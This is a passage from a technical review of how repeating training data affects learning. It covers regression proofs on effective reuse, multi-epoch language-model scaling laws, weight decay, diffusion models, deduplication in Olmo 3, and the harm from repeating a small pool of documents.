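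Sparse parities remain hard even when each example is used twice, so hidden progress probably can't explain the speedup that Liu and colleagues found from training on small samples of these tasks. The proofs also assume independent inputs. Dandi and colleagues point out that real datasets contain many similar examples, so a single pass over one may already provide some of the benefit of reusing examples.

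### How many extra passes count as fresh data

These proofs are about finding a hidden direction at all. For ordinary linear regression, a more practical question is how much new data a repeated pass is worth. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, define the effective reuse rate as

$$E(K,N) = \frac{N'}{N},$$

where $N'$ is the smallest number of examples with which a single pass does as well on new data as $K$ epochs on $N$ examples. Both runs use their best constant step size. If five epochs on a million examples do as well as one pass over four million, the rate is 4.

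Suppose the answers contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and the curvature is the same in each of $d$ directions. Yan and colleagues proved that the avoidable part of the loss is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{8}\cdot\frac{\ln(KN)}{KN} \;\text{ for } K \ll \ln N, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{2N} \;\text{ for } K \gg \ln N.$$

In the first case, the loss depends only on the total number of examples processed, so $E$ is close to $K$. The second expression is the error of the best possible fit to $N$ noisy examples, which further epochs can't reduce. A single pass over $N'$ examples reaches the same error when $N'/N \approx \tfrac14\ln N'$, so $E$ levels off at about $\tfrac14\ln N$, or roughly 3.5 for a million examples. If some directions have much lower curvature than average, this limit is higher.

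Two assumptions weaken this result. The proof requires $K$ to grow no faster than $N^{0.1}$. If the proportionality constant is 1, this bound exceeds $\ln N$ only above about 3 quadrillion examples. Yan and colleagues chose that exponent for convenience, and their simulations show the same levelling off with far smaller datasets. The proof also assumes a constant step size, which matters more. If the step size shrinks during training, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the best possible fit, and the limit on $E$ no longer grows with $N$.

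The limit grows faster in their second model, where each example contains one feature and some features are much rarer than others. As with untouched directions, repetition can't teach the model about a feature that never appears. A larger dataset includes more of the rare features, which take more passes to learn. In the simulated case, the limit grows roughly as $N^{2/7}$, so ten times as much data nearly doubles it.

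Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. With 1 billion tokens, $E$ had fallen to 75% of $K$ after about five epochs. The number of epochs needed to reach that point grew roughly with the logarithm of dataset size. The dataset sizes span only a factor of ten, so other growth rates might also fit.

A regression model with a shrinking step size gives similar support for repeating larger datasets more. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, assume that the inputs vary by an amount proportional to $i^{-a}$ in the $i$th direction and that this direction accounts for a share of the answer proportional to $i^{-b}$. After $L$ steps on single examples drawn from a set of $N$, and for a large enough model, the main terms in the error are

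$$L^{-(b-1)/a} \;\text{ from directions not yet learned, and }\; \frac{L^{1/a}}{N} \;\text{ from fitted noise.}$$

The first term falls with training and the second rises, and they are equal when $L = N^{a/b}$, which is $N^{a/b-1}$ passes over the data. Up to this limit, repeated examples reduce the error at the same rate as fresh ones, provided $a \ge b > 1$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, the limit is on the order of 10 passes for a thousand examples and 100 passes for a million.

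If $b$ is larger than $a$, but by less than 1, the answer depends mostly on directions in which the inputs vary a lot, so a single pass with a well-chosen step size achieves the best rate in this analysis. Extra passes also help little when the model is too small for the dataset, because the model's size limits how low the error can go. Even where reuse helps, the theorem gives growth rates without constants, so it doesn't determine exactly how many epochs are worthwhile. Lin and colleagues also assume normally distributed inputs and draw examples at random, whereas ordinary epochs use each example once before repeating any.

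*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) covers training that repeats the same batches in the same order. It separates step-to-step progress from the overfitting that builds up over epochs, and derives rules for when to stop training. A different regression model covers datasets where only some examples are duplicated.

### Memorization after generalization

In the model of Lin and colleagues, useful learning comes first and overfitting follows. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same order in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Its experiments and simplified mathematical model show that a diffusion model begins to produce good new samples after a training time that doesn't depend on the size of the training set. It begins to memorize training examples later, after a time proportional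 to the number of examples.

Doubling the dataset therefore doubles the time before memorization starts, leaving a longer period when it is safe to stop. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the model, overfitting disappears even with unlimited training. Below that size, a model with enough capacity to memorize can still generalize well if training stops in time.

The number of times a model sees each example in a given training time depends on the batch size. Suppose memorization starts at a time proportional to the dataset size. If every step uses the same number of examples, memorization then starts after a fixed number of exposures per example. If every step uses the whole dataset, each example gets one exposure per step, so the number of exposures before memorization grows with the dataset. A linear relationship between dataset size and time is therefore not enough to show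 that memorization starts after a fixed number of repeats.

In grokking, stopping early leaves a network that has only memorized, while in a diffusion model it prevents memorization. The order depends on which part of the solution changes slowly:

| Model | Changes quickly | Changes slowly | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, Xu and colleagues | Fit to the training examples | Random starting weights fade | Poor generalization |
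| Weak core feature, *Statistical Vignettes* | Accidental matches with the labels | The useful feature grows | Poor generalization |
| Multi-pass regression, Lin and colleagues | Strong directions in the data | Fitted noise builds up | Less overfitting |
| Diffusion models, Bonnaire and colleagues | Quality of new samples | Memorization of training examples | Less memorization |

The first and third rows both describe linear regression, so the type of model doesn't determine the order. Xu and colleagues start from large random weights and assume exact answers, so training has an initial error to remove. Lin and colleagues start from zero, which avoids that error, but they assume noisy answers, and long training adds error by fitting the noise.

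## Repeating a whole text corpus in language-model pretraining

The regression proofs show how the value of extra passes grows with dataset size, but measuring that value for text requires experiments. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters on subsets of C4, a web corpus. Each run repeated its whole subset in a new order every epoch, and the longest runs lasted 1,500 epochs.

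In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made a single pass over 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's held-out loss was only 0.5% higher. On 19 language tasks, a smaller model did about as well after four epochs of repeated text as after one epoch of fresh text, but its scores dropped with more repetition. These results are the source of the rule of thumb that training for four epochs is almost as good as training on fresh text.

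### Counting repeated text as fresh text

Muennighoff and colleagues summarized their runs with a formula for effective data. If a model makes $R$ passes over $U$ unique tokens, it learns about as much as it would from a single pass over

$$D' = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/15.4}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs count as 3.7 corpora of fresh text, and 16 epochs count as 10.6. However long training lasts, the total never exceeds 16.4.

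According to this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. Real runs do overfit, and the formula badly underestimated the loss of some that did, including runs of 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the overfitted runs from the fit because a developer could avoid overfitting by stopping earlier. The constant 15.4 therefore describes only how the benefit of repetition fades. Other studies measured the harm from repeating data too many times.

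### The value and the cost of a repeated token

In September 2026, Chai and Xiong published measurements of both. Their main grid has five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, trained on web text for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. The models had no weight decay or dropout. Each repeated run has two baselines, both single passes by a model of the same size:

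- A single pass over the same $U$ tokens shows what the extra epochs add. This is the relevant comparison for someone who has no more text and must decide whether to keep training.
- A single pass over $D = RU$ fresh tokens takes the same amount of computing and shows how much better new text would have been.

To find the value of a repeated token, they look up $U_{\mathrm{eq}}$, the number of fresh tokens with which a single pass reaches the same loss as the repeated run. The value is then

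$$\eta = \frac{U_{\mathrm{eq}}-U}{D-U},$$

which is 1 if repeats are as good as new text and 0 if they add nothing. (Yan and colleagues' effective reuse rate is based on the same idea.) For example, a model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and ended with the loss expected from 46.2 billion fresh ones. The second pass was worth 21.2 billion tokens out of 25 billion, so $\eta$ is 0.85.

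That estimate is less precise than it looks. Chai and Xiong give loss in bits per byte, which uses base-2 logarithms and divides by the text's length in bytes, so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Their single-pass models typically scored between 1.0 and 1.2. A change of 0.002 in the 59-million-parameter model's loss could put $\eta$ anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12, because by that point more data barely changes the loss.

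Across the grid, a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh data. With more epochs, the value depended on the amount of training per parameter. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth nothing in runs with 5 training tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 in runs with 300. The value falls to one half at roughly

$$R_{1/2} \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

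epochs, where $N$ is the number of parameters. This is an average over all the repeats, so the last epoch is worth less than half.

The cost compared with fresh text follows a different formula. The excess loss, in bits per byte, is about

$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\frac{N}{U}.$$

The variable $z$ is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The parameter count $N$ used for $z$ includes the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers), but the $N$ in the half-value formula excludes them.

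For a model with 300 million parameters that makes four passes over 1.5 billion unique tokens, $z = 3 \times 0.3/1.5 = 0.6$, and the excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 1% of the total loss. The model trains on 6 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. If that token total stays fixed, so that more epochs mean a smaller corpus, the half-value point is about 5.5 epochs. If the model instead kept training on all 1.5 billion unique tokens, the half-value point would be about six epochs. These calculations ignore the difference in how the two formulas count parameters.

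Loss falls slowly as data grows, so training for four epochs can raise it by only 1% compared with training on fresh data, even though repeated tokens lose half their value soon afterwards. Suppose the 4.5 billion repeated tokens in this example are worth 60% as much as fresh ones. The model then learns as much as it would from 4.2 billion fresh tokens instead of 6 billion, and this 30% shortfall changes the loss only slightly.

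Runs with the same $N$, $U$ and $R$ can still end with different losses, depending on the order and type of text. When Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on, held-out loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. In a 511-million-parameter model, this order also reduced the gap between loss on seen and unseen text from 0.10 to 0.005, so a small generalization gap doesn't guarantee a good model. A small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte worse after 16 epochs than at its best epoch count, while the same model trained on books was no worse.

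### Comparing pretraining with modular addition

The variable $z$ also gives a way to compare language-model training with the small experiments on grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 227,000 parameters, and each of its 3,830 training sums has one answer to predict, so each counts as one token. Over 40,000 epochs,

$$z = 39{,}999 \times \frac{227{,}000}{3{,}830} \approx 2.4\ \text{million}.$$

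| Run | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single pass | any | any | 1 | 0 |
| Largest four-epoch run, Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 44 billion | 4 | 0.6 |
| Worked example | 300 million | 1.5 billion | 4 | 0.6 |
| Heaviest repetition in the grid, Chai and Xiong | 49 million | 7.2 million | 16 | about 100 |
| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | 227,000 | 3,830 | 40,000 | about 2.4 million |

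The modular-addition run's value on this scale is about four million times that of a typical four-epoch run. It is also more than 20,000 times the largest value in Chai and Xiong's grid, so their law can't predict the run's loss. Extrapolated that far, the law gives an excess of about 130,000 bits per byte, but the network ended up predicting held-out sums almost perfectly. Modular addition has an exact rule for the network to find, and Nanda and colleagues used strong weight decay, while Chai and Xiong used none.

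### Whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs

Studies have disagreed about how the best number of epochs changes with model size. Chai and Xiong trace much of the disagreement to what each study keeps constant as the model grows, and they reproduced three different trends:

| Kept constant | Change in $z$ as the model grows | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | Rises | Best epoch count falls from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
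| Unique tokens per parameter | Falls slightly | Best epoch count stays at about 4 on web text |
| Total training tokens per parameter, half of them from a repeated subset | Falls slightly | Repetition costs a fifth to a third less at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million |

The slight fall in $z$ comes from the embeddings, which make up a smaller share of a larger model. If four epochs work best for a small model, a developer can therefore use the same number for a larger one, provided the corpus grows with it. If the corpus stays the same size, fewer epochs should work best for the larger model.

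With a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens, a second epoch kept nearly all its value at every model size tested. But over four epochs, the average value of a repeat fell from 0.81 in a model with 59 million parameters to 0.59 in one with 1 billion. The effective-data formula gives 0.91 for both because it doesn't include model size.

One remaining disagreement is whether repeats keep more of their value in runs with more training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that they do, while Qin and colleagues reported the opposite earlier in 2026. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to Qin and colleagues' method, which inferred the value from a fitted law. They argue that where loss barely changes with data, a tiny error in the fit produces a large error in the inferred value. But Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay for each run, which could change the trend.

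### A separate penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues proposed a law that can describe overfitting. It counts repeated tokens in full and then adds a cost for repeating them:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\frac{N}{U}.$$

The first three terms are the standard law for single-pass training. $E$ is the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and the next two terms are the loss added by too small a model and too little training. The last term is a constant $P$ times $z$.

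The effective-data formula implies that a repeated run can never end up worse than a single pass over the same text. In Chai and Xiong's grid, however, 21 of the 80 repeated runs with a matching single pass did end up worse, which the penalty law allows for. In Lovelace and colleagues' own multi-epoch runs, of up to 16 epochs, the penalty law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

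A more detailed version of the law has a penalty that grows faster than the number of extra epochs. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, going from 8 to 16 epochs lowers the loss due to too little training from 0.58 to 0.43 nats per token, but raises the penalty from 0.135 to about 0.48. The model still learns from the extra epochs, but its total loss rises by about 0.2.

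The two laws also led to opposite advice on how to use more compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended adding epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a certain compute budget, it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. To test the advice, they used each law to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of compute, then trained both models. The model chosen with the effective-data law had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.3 after seven epochs. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The model chosen with the penalty law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.7 after three epochs.

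Lovelace and colleagues also traced the earlier advice to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used in the single-pass part of their law. Those constants had been fitted to another team's training runs and explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass results. Constants fitted to their own runs explain 99%. With these constants, the effective-data law also favors larger models and fewer epochs.

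### How far regularization moves the limit

The best number of epochs also depends heavily on how the model is trained. With a weight decay of 0.1, Muennighoff and colleagues found that 59 epochs worked best for a 146-million-parameter model trained on 100 million unique tokens. Without weight decay, Chai and Xiong found that four epochs worked best for a 185-million-parameter model trained on 206 million tokens, and that 12 epochs were worse than one. The training methods differed in other ways, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference. But the two best epoch counts differ by more than a factor of ten, so any single limit on epochs is hard to defend.

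In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of regularization. They fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest possible loss, with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or parameters made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting.

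With this tuning, larger models were consistently better. The loss approached an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best run without the extra regularization. The largest of the four model sizes that Kim and colleagues trained performed best, even though it trained for eight epochs and so had a $z$ of about 49. At that $z$, Chai and Xiong's law, which they fitted without weight decay, would predict an excess of 1.3 bits per byte, more than the entire loss of their typical single-pass model.

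The best number of epochs was still modest, at 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. Strong weight decay made very large models worth training on a small corpus, but not for hundreds of epochs. If the optimizer applies weight decay in the usual way, these settings shrink each weight by 0.2 to 0.5% per step at the peak learning rate, compared with 0.1% in Nanda and colleagues' grokking run. Some language models are therefore now trained with weight decay as strong as in the grokking experiments, but with thousands of times fewer passes over the data.

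Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match an average of infinitely many models of infinite size. Averaging five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was equivalent to using the ordinary method with 3.75 times as much data, while one regularized model was equivalent to using it with 2.09 times as much. The averaged models worked better with about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, probably because averaging cancels some of their individual overfitting.

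When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, single-pass loss got worse at every compute budget, but the repetition penalty $P$ fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. With 250 million unique tokens and enough compute, the lower penalty outweighed the worse single-pass loss. The best perplexity under their scaling law was 20.3 with the stronger weight decay and 23.1 with the weaker.

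Another approach is to change the text slightly each time the model trains on it, much as random cropping did in the image experiments. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used strong weight decay and trained models to predict the next token both in the original text and in a copy with some tokens hidden at random. With 100 million unique tokens, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, averaged over five random seeds. They estimate that masking is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text at budgets of 200 to 400 million tokens. The gain was much smaller in small models, and the method needs an extra pass through the network at every step.

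Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 epochs but raised it by 0.021 with a single epoch. Like strong weight decay, it helps only when the model would otherwise overfit.

### Diffusion language models

Most diffusion language models learn mainly by filling in masked tokens using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token from the text before it. Each pass masks a different random selection of tokens, so a repeated passage gives the model a new prediction task.

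Diffusion language models seem to tolerate far more repetition than autoregressive models. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to more than 20,000 runs and found that overfitting begins after a number of epochs proportional to $U^{0.39}/N^{0.55}$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters. The law gives 430 epochs for a model with 400 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, and 1,098 for one with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens.

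The larger figure is an extreme extrapolation, since it would mean training on more than a quadrillion tokens. Ni and colleagues also report that their fit tends to predict too many epochs and too small a model. They found that in single-pass training, diffusion models need two to five times as much data as ordinary language models for the same amount of computing. Diffusion models may therefore tolerate repetition partly because they learn less from each exposure.

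Earlier comparisons had found that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when text is scarce, but those comparisons used weak weight decay. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the ordinary model's lower number in the second row doesn't prove that it is better. But most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage disappeared once both models had strong weight decay. A model that can train for hundreds of epochs without overfitting doesn't necessarily learn more from its data.

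### Whether held-out loss falls a second time

Two of these studies reported epoch-wise double descent in language models. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained several models on 100 million unique tokens, the loss was higher at 200 epochs than with less training, but lower again in longer runs. Ni and colleagues saw double descent in a small share of their longest diffusion runs.

Neither group investigated it further. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of these runs out of their fit, and Ni and colleagues cut off the second peak. Each point in Muennighoff and colleagues' plot is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the plot doesn't show a single model getting worse and then recovering. Their lowest losses on 100 million tokens came at around 20 to 60 epochs, which suggests that the second fall didn't produce a better model than stopping early.

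Repeated text may provide the conditions for double descent without deliberate mislabelling. In a closed corpus, a long passage usually appears with only one continuation, which can act like a wrong label that never changes. Nobody has tested whether this caused the second fall in these runs.

The other studies didn't train for long enough to show whether loss eventually falls a second time. Lovelace and colleagues stopped at 16 epochs and say their law doesn't cover double descent. Chai and Xiong reached 64 epochs, but only with their three smallest models, whose loss had not clearly started to rise. A second fall in average loss would also be a much smaller change than the jump in held-out accuracy during grokking. Testing for anything like grokking in text would require training one model on a fixed corpus well past the point where it can predict almost every training token.

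## Repeats inside a single pass

Developers usually say a model trained for one epoch if it went through their prepared text once. But that text can contain many copies of the same document, either because the developers repeated their best material on purpose or because their filters missed duplicates. Reports on models with open training data show that both are common.

### Epochs per source in real training runs

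The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, a family of open language models, on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. One pass over this mix counts as one epoch in the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). But the developers drew the mix unevenly from a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens:

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Mix divided by pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
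| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Research papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

The mix has 419 billion more tokens of code, mathematics and research papers than the pool does, so at least 7% of the epoch is repeats. The web text adds more repeats, even though the mix contains only about half as much of it as the pool. The developers sorted web pages by topic, scored them for quality, dropped the worst and included several copies of the best. In one example from the report, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times, which was the limit for any page.

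Olmo 3 then went through a second stage of 100 billion tokens. This stage included some of the best pretraining text, so the model probably trained on some documents again. It also included 5.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages that another language model had rewritten, and the originals were in the pretraining pool.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the previous generation, OLMo 2, trained for one epoch at 1 and 7 billion parameters, 1.2 epochs at 13 billion and 1.5 epochs at 32 billion. If the extra half epoch covered the mix evenly, the largest model trained on half of its text twice. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the number of epochs for each source in each of three training phases.

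Some runs come closer to a true single pass. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on 400 billion tokens from a 450-billion-token mix. The run covered 0.89 epochs of each source and repeated no document. However, two of the web sources overlap, and the developers didn't remove the near-duplicates between them.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is another copy of the same text. A near-duplicate differs only slightly, as when two websites publish the same article under different headers. A semantic duplicate expresses the same content in different words or another language.

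Olmo 3's developers started with 38.7 billion web documents, of which 67% were exact duplicates. Of the 12.8 billion that remained, 23% were near-duplicates. The developers then removed extra copies of any repeated passage of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), which cut the text by another 14%. Pages with many copies tend to be higher quality, but the developers preferred to remove the duplicates first and then decide for themselves which pages to repeat.

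Some duplicates can survive this process. The developers split the documents into 32 groups to look for near-duplicates and 57 groups to look for repeated passages, so they could miss copies that fell into different groups. Short passages, such as copyright notices, could also remain in the text many times.

Semantic duplicates are harder to define, because two texts may change a weak model in different ways but a stronger one in much the same way. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* by comparing gradients, which show how training on a document would change a model's weights. If two documents have nearly parallel gradients, training on the second largely repeats the update from the first. The team altered each of 1,000 educational web texts in several ways, such as translating it into Chinese, French or German, or capitalizing every other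 letter. They then compared the gradient similarity between each text and its altered version with the similarity between unrelated English texts.

In weaker models, some altered versions were no closer to their originals than unrelated English texts were, because the gradients mostly reflected language and capitalization. In stronger models, the altered versions were consistently closer. The same corpus can therefore be more repetitive for a stronger model.

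Kazdan and colleagues describe this with a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the difference between documents' gradients comes from their meaning instead of their wording. If $n$ documents express $K$ different meanings equally often, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents. For example, 10 million documents with 1 million different meanings are worth about 5 million independent ones if $\rho$ is 0.1, but only 1.7 million if $\rho$ is 0.5.

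Semantic duplicates also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues took 190 million documents from an already deduplicated corpus and used another model to represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers. They measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. The typical distance shrank steadily in samples of up to about a million documents, but much faster in samples of more than 10 million. In a corpus written by language models, the faster decline began at about a tenth of the size.

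The evidence that semantic duplicates harm training is weaker. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so they used exact copies as a stand-in. When they drew the training text from a small pool of documents, their smallest models were largely unaffected, but their largest, with 344 million parameters, got worse. However, the largest model trained on ten times as many tokens as the smallest, so its training repeated each document about ten times as often. Exact copies also differ from semantic duplicates such as translations, which can teach a model something new, such as the vocabulary of another language.

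### Repeating a tenth of the training text

Exact copies are easier to study because researchers can control how many there are. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small part of the training text and found that held-out loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. They linked the damage to weaker induction heads, which copy from earlier text.

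Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, point out that Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the larger models got too little training for their size. They ran a similar experiment with training lengths scaled to model size, using six models with 34 to 344 million parameters and between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter. (The largest model trained only at 20.)

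In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that the model saw once. The other 10% came from a separate pool of documents that it saw $R$ times each, with $R$ as high as 20,000. The copies were spread randomly through training. If the run has $T$ tokens in total, the pool contains

$$D_r = \frac{0.1\,T}{R}$$

distinct tokens, so more repeats mean a smaller pool. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, about 690 million of them from the pool. That could mean 69 million tokens repeated 10 times or 690,000 tokens repeated 1,000 times.

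Held-out loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats for every model size. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool for the smallest model and about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool for the largest. In the worst cases, loss was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition. Repeating an even smaller pool still more times generally did less harm, but in some runs the loss recovered only slightly.

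To convert these losses into wasted compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to their runs without repetition:

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^5\, C^{-0.317},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93. With the most harmful repetition, the loss was about 3.0, which a run without repetition would reach with 67% of the compute. For the smallest model, the equivalent figure was 81%.

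If the repeated tokens had been useless, each run should have done about as well as one with 90% of the compute. Most of the damage to the largest model must therefore have come from repetition making it worse at predicting other text. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the curve has three constants fitted to only six data points, and each run used a single random seed.

### Why many copies of a tiny pool do less harm

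Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the intermediate peak in linear regression. In their model, the target depends on many inputs, but the regression uses only $m$ of them, so the effect of the hidden inputs looks like noise. This noise tends to average out across different examples, but copies of the same example share the same noise, so it adds up and the regression fits it as if it were a pattern.

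Suppose there are $n$ unique examples and $d$ others that appear $r$ times each. Take a direction in the space of visible inputs that the unique examples cover with strength $a$ and a single copy of each repeated example covers with strength $b$. In that direction, the noise adds an error proportional to

$$\frac{a+r^2b}{(a+rb)^2}.$$

This error rises with $r$ but never exceeds $1/b$, because once the learner fits a repeated example almost exactly, further copies have little effect. The repeated examples can also distort at most $d$ directions, so the total damage from a tiny pool is limited.

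For example, take 100 visible inputs, 9,000 unique examples and another 1,000 places in the training set for repeated ones. The table gives the approximate extra test loss compared with 10,000 different examples, as a fraction of the variance that the hidden inputs cause:

| Distinct repeated examples | Copies of each | Extra test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.027 |
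| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |

With 100 copies, each repeated example has about as much influence in its own direction as all 9,000 unique examples together. A single example with 1,000 copies has even more influence, but in only one of the 100 directions.

The peak appears because the pool shrinks as the number of copies grows. Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the loss can also peak when the pool is fixed in size, but by their formula the loss can then only rise with $r$.

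By analogy, a language model may be able to store a tiny pool without changing its other predictions much. The regression has no attention, layers or gradual training, so it shows only that duplicates can produce such a peak without them.

It may also help explain why repetition was useful in Charton and Kempe's two-set training, which similarly mixed a small repeated set with fresh examples. The harm in the regression comes entirely from the part of the answer that the learner can't predict from its input. That part is large in text but absent when the task is to compute a greatest common divisor.

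### Extrapolating the worst case

Across the model sizes they tested, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most harmful number of repeats and the corresponding pool size, in tokens, roughly follow

$$R_{\mathrm{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{peak}} = 7.58 \times 10^{-10}\,N^{1.84},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size roughly halves the most harmful number of repeats and makes the pool about 3.6 times larger. The length of training made little difference to the number of repeats.

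This law can't hold for very large models. At about 62 billion parameters, it predicts that a single exposure, which involves no repetition, is the most harmful number. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore advise against using it for exact predictions at that scale. They interpret the trend as a sign that a model's capacity to memorize grows faster than compute. But in their fit, the most harmful pool size grows as $C^{0.93}$, slightly slower than compute, though much faster than the number of training tokens.

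For a 7-billion-parameter model, the law gives about eight repeats, close to Olmo 3's limit of seven. That is weak evidence against the limit, because that model is 20 times larger than any in the experiment. Olmo 3's developers also repeated their best web pages, while Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated random documents.

### Repeating a scarce domain

Developers often repeat text from one domain, such as mathematics or a language with little written material, because they want the model to improve in that domain. Studies of this practice therefore measure held-out loss on text from that domain instead of on the whole mix.

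In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. When they mixed a limited amount of German with fresh English, the best number of repeats grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far above the usual rule of four epochs for a whole corpus. They attribute the difference to the fresh text, which slows overfitting.

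Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

Repeating the very best text isn't always worthwhile. When Sedova and colleagues treated high-quality web text as the scarce domain, using the top 10% of documents gave a loss of 2.33 after 30 billion tokens, while using the top 1%, which required more repetition, gave a higher loss of 2.80.

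Fewer repeats are useful when the scarce text makes up most of the training mix. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) took 80% of their training tokens from a domain with 100 million unique tokens. They trained models with 520 million parameters on mathematical and scientific text, repeating it 4, 8 or 16 times. Eight repeats worked best. Sixteen raised the loss by about 0.5 nats in two experiments with six random seeds each, even though those runs were twice as long. Because training length grew with the number of repeats, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

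The best number of repeats for a small model can be a poor choice for a larger one. In Wang and Kanamori's tests on a collection of court decisions, the number of repeats that worked best for an 80-million-parameter model gave a 520-million-parameter model a loss 2.5 nats higher than the best number tested at that size.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the opposite trend, with larger models benefiting from slightly more repeats. They increased both total training tokens and unique domain tokens in proportion to model size, while Wang and Kanamori kept unique domain text fixed. Chai and Xiong found that the trend for whole-corpus repetition also depends on what stays constant as the model grows.

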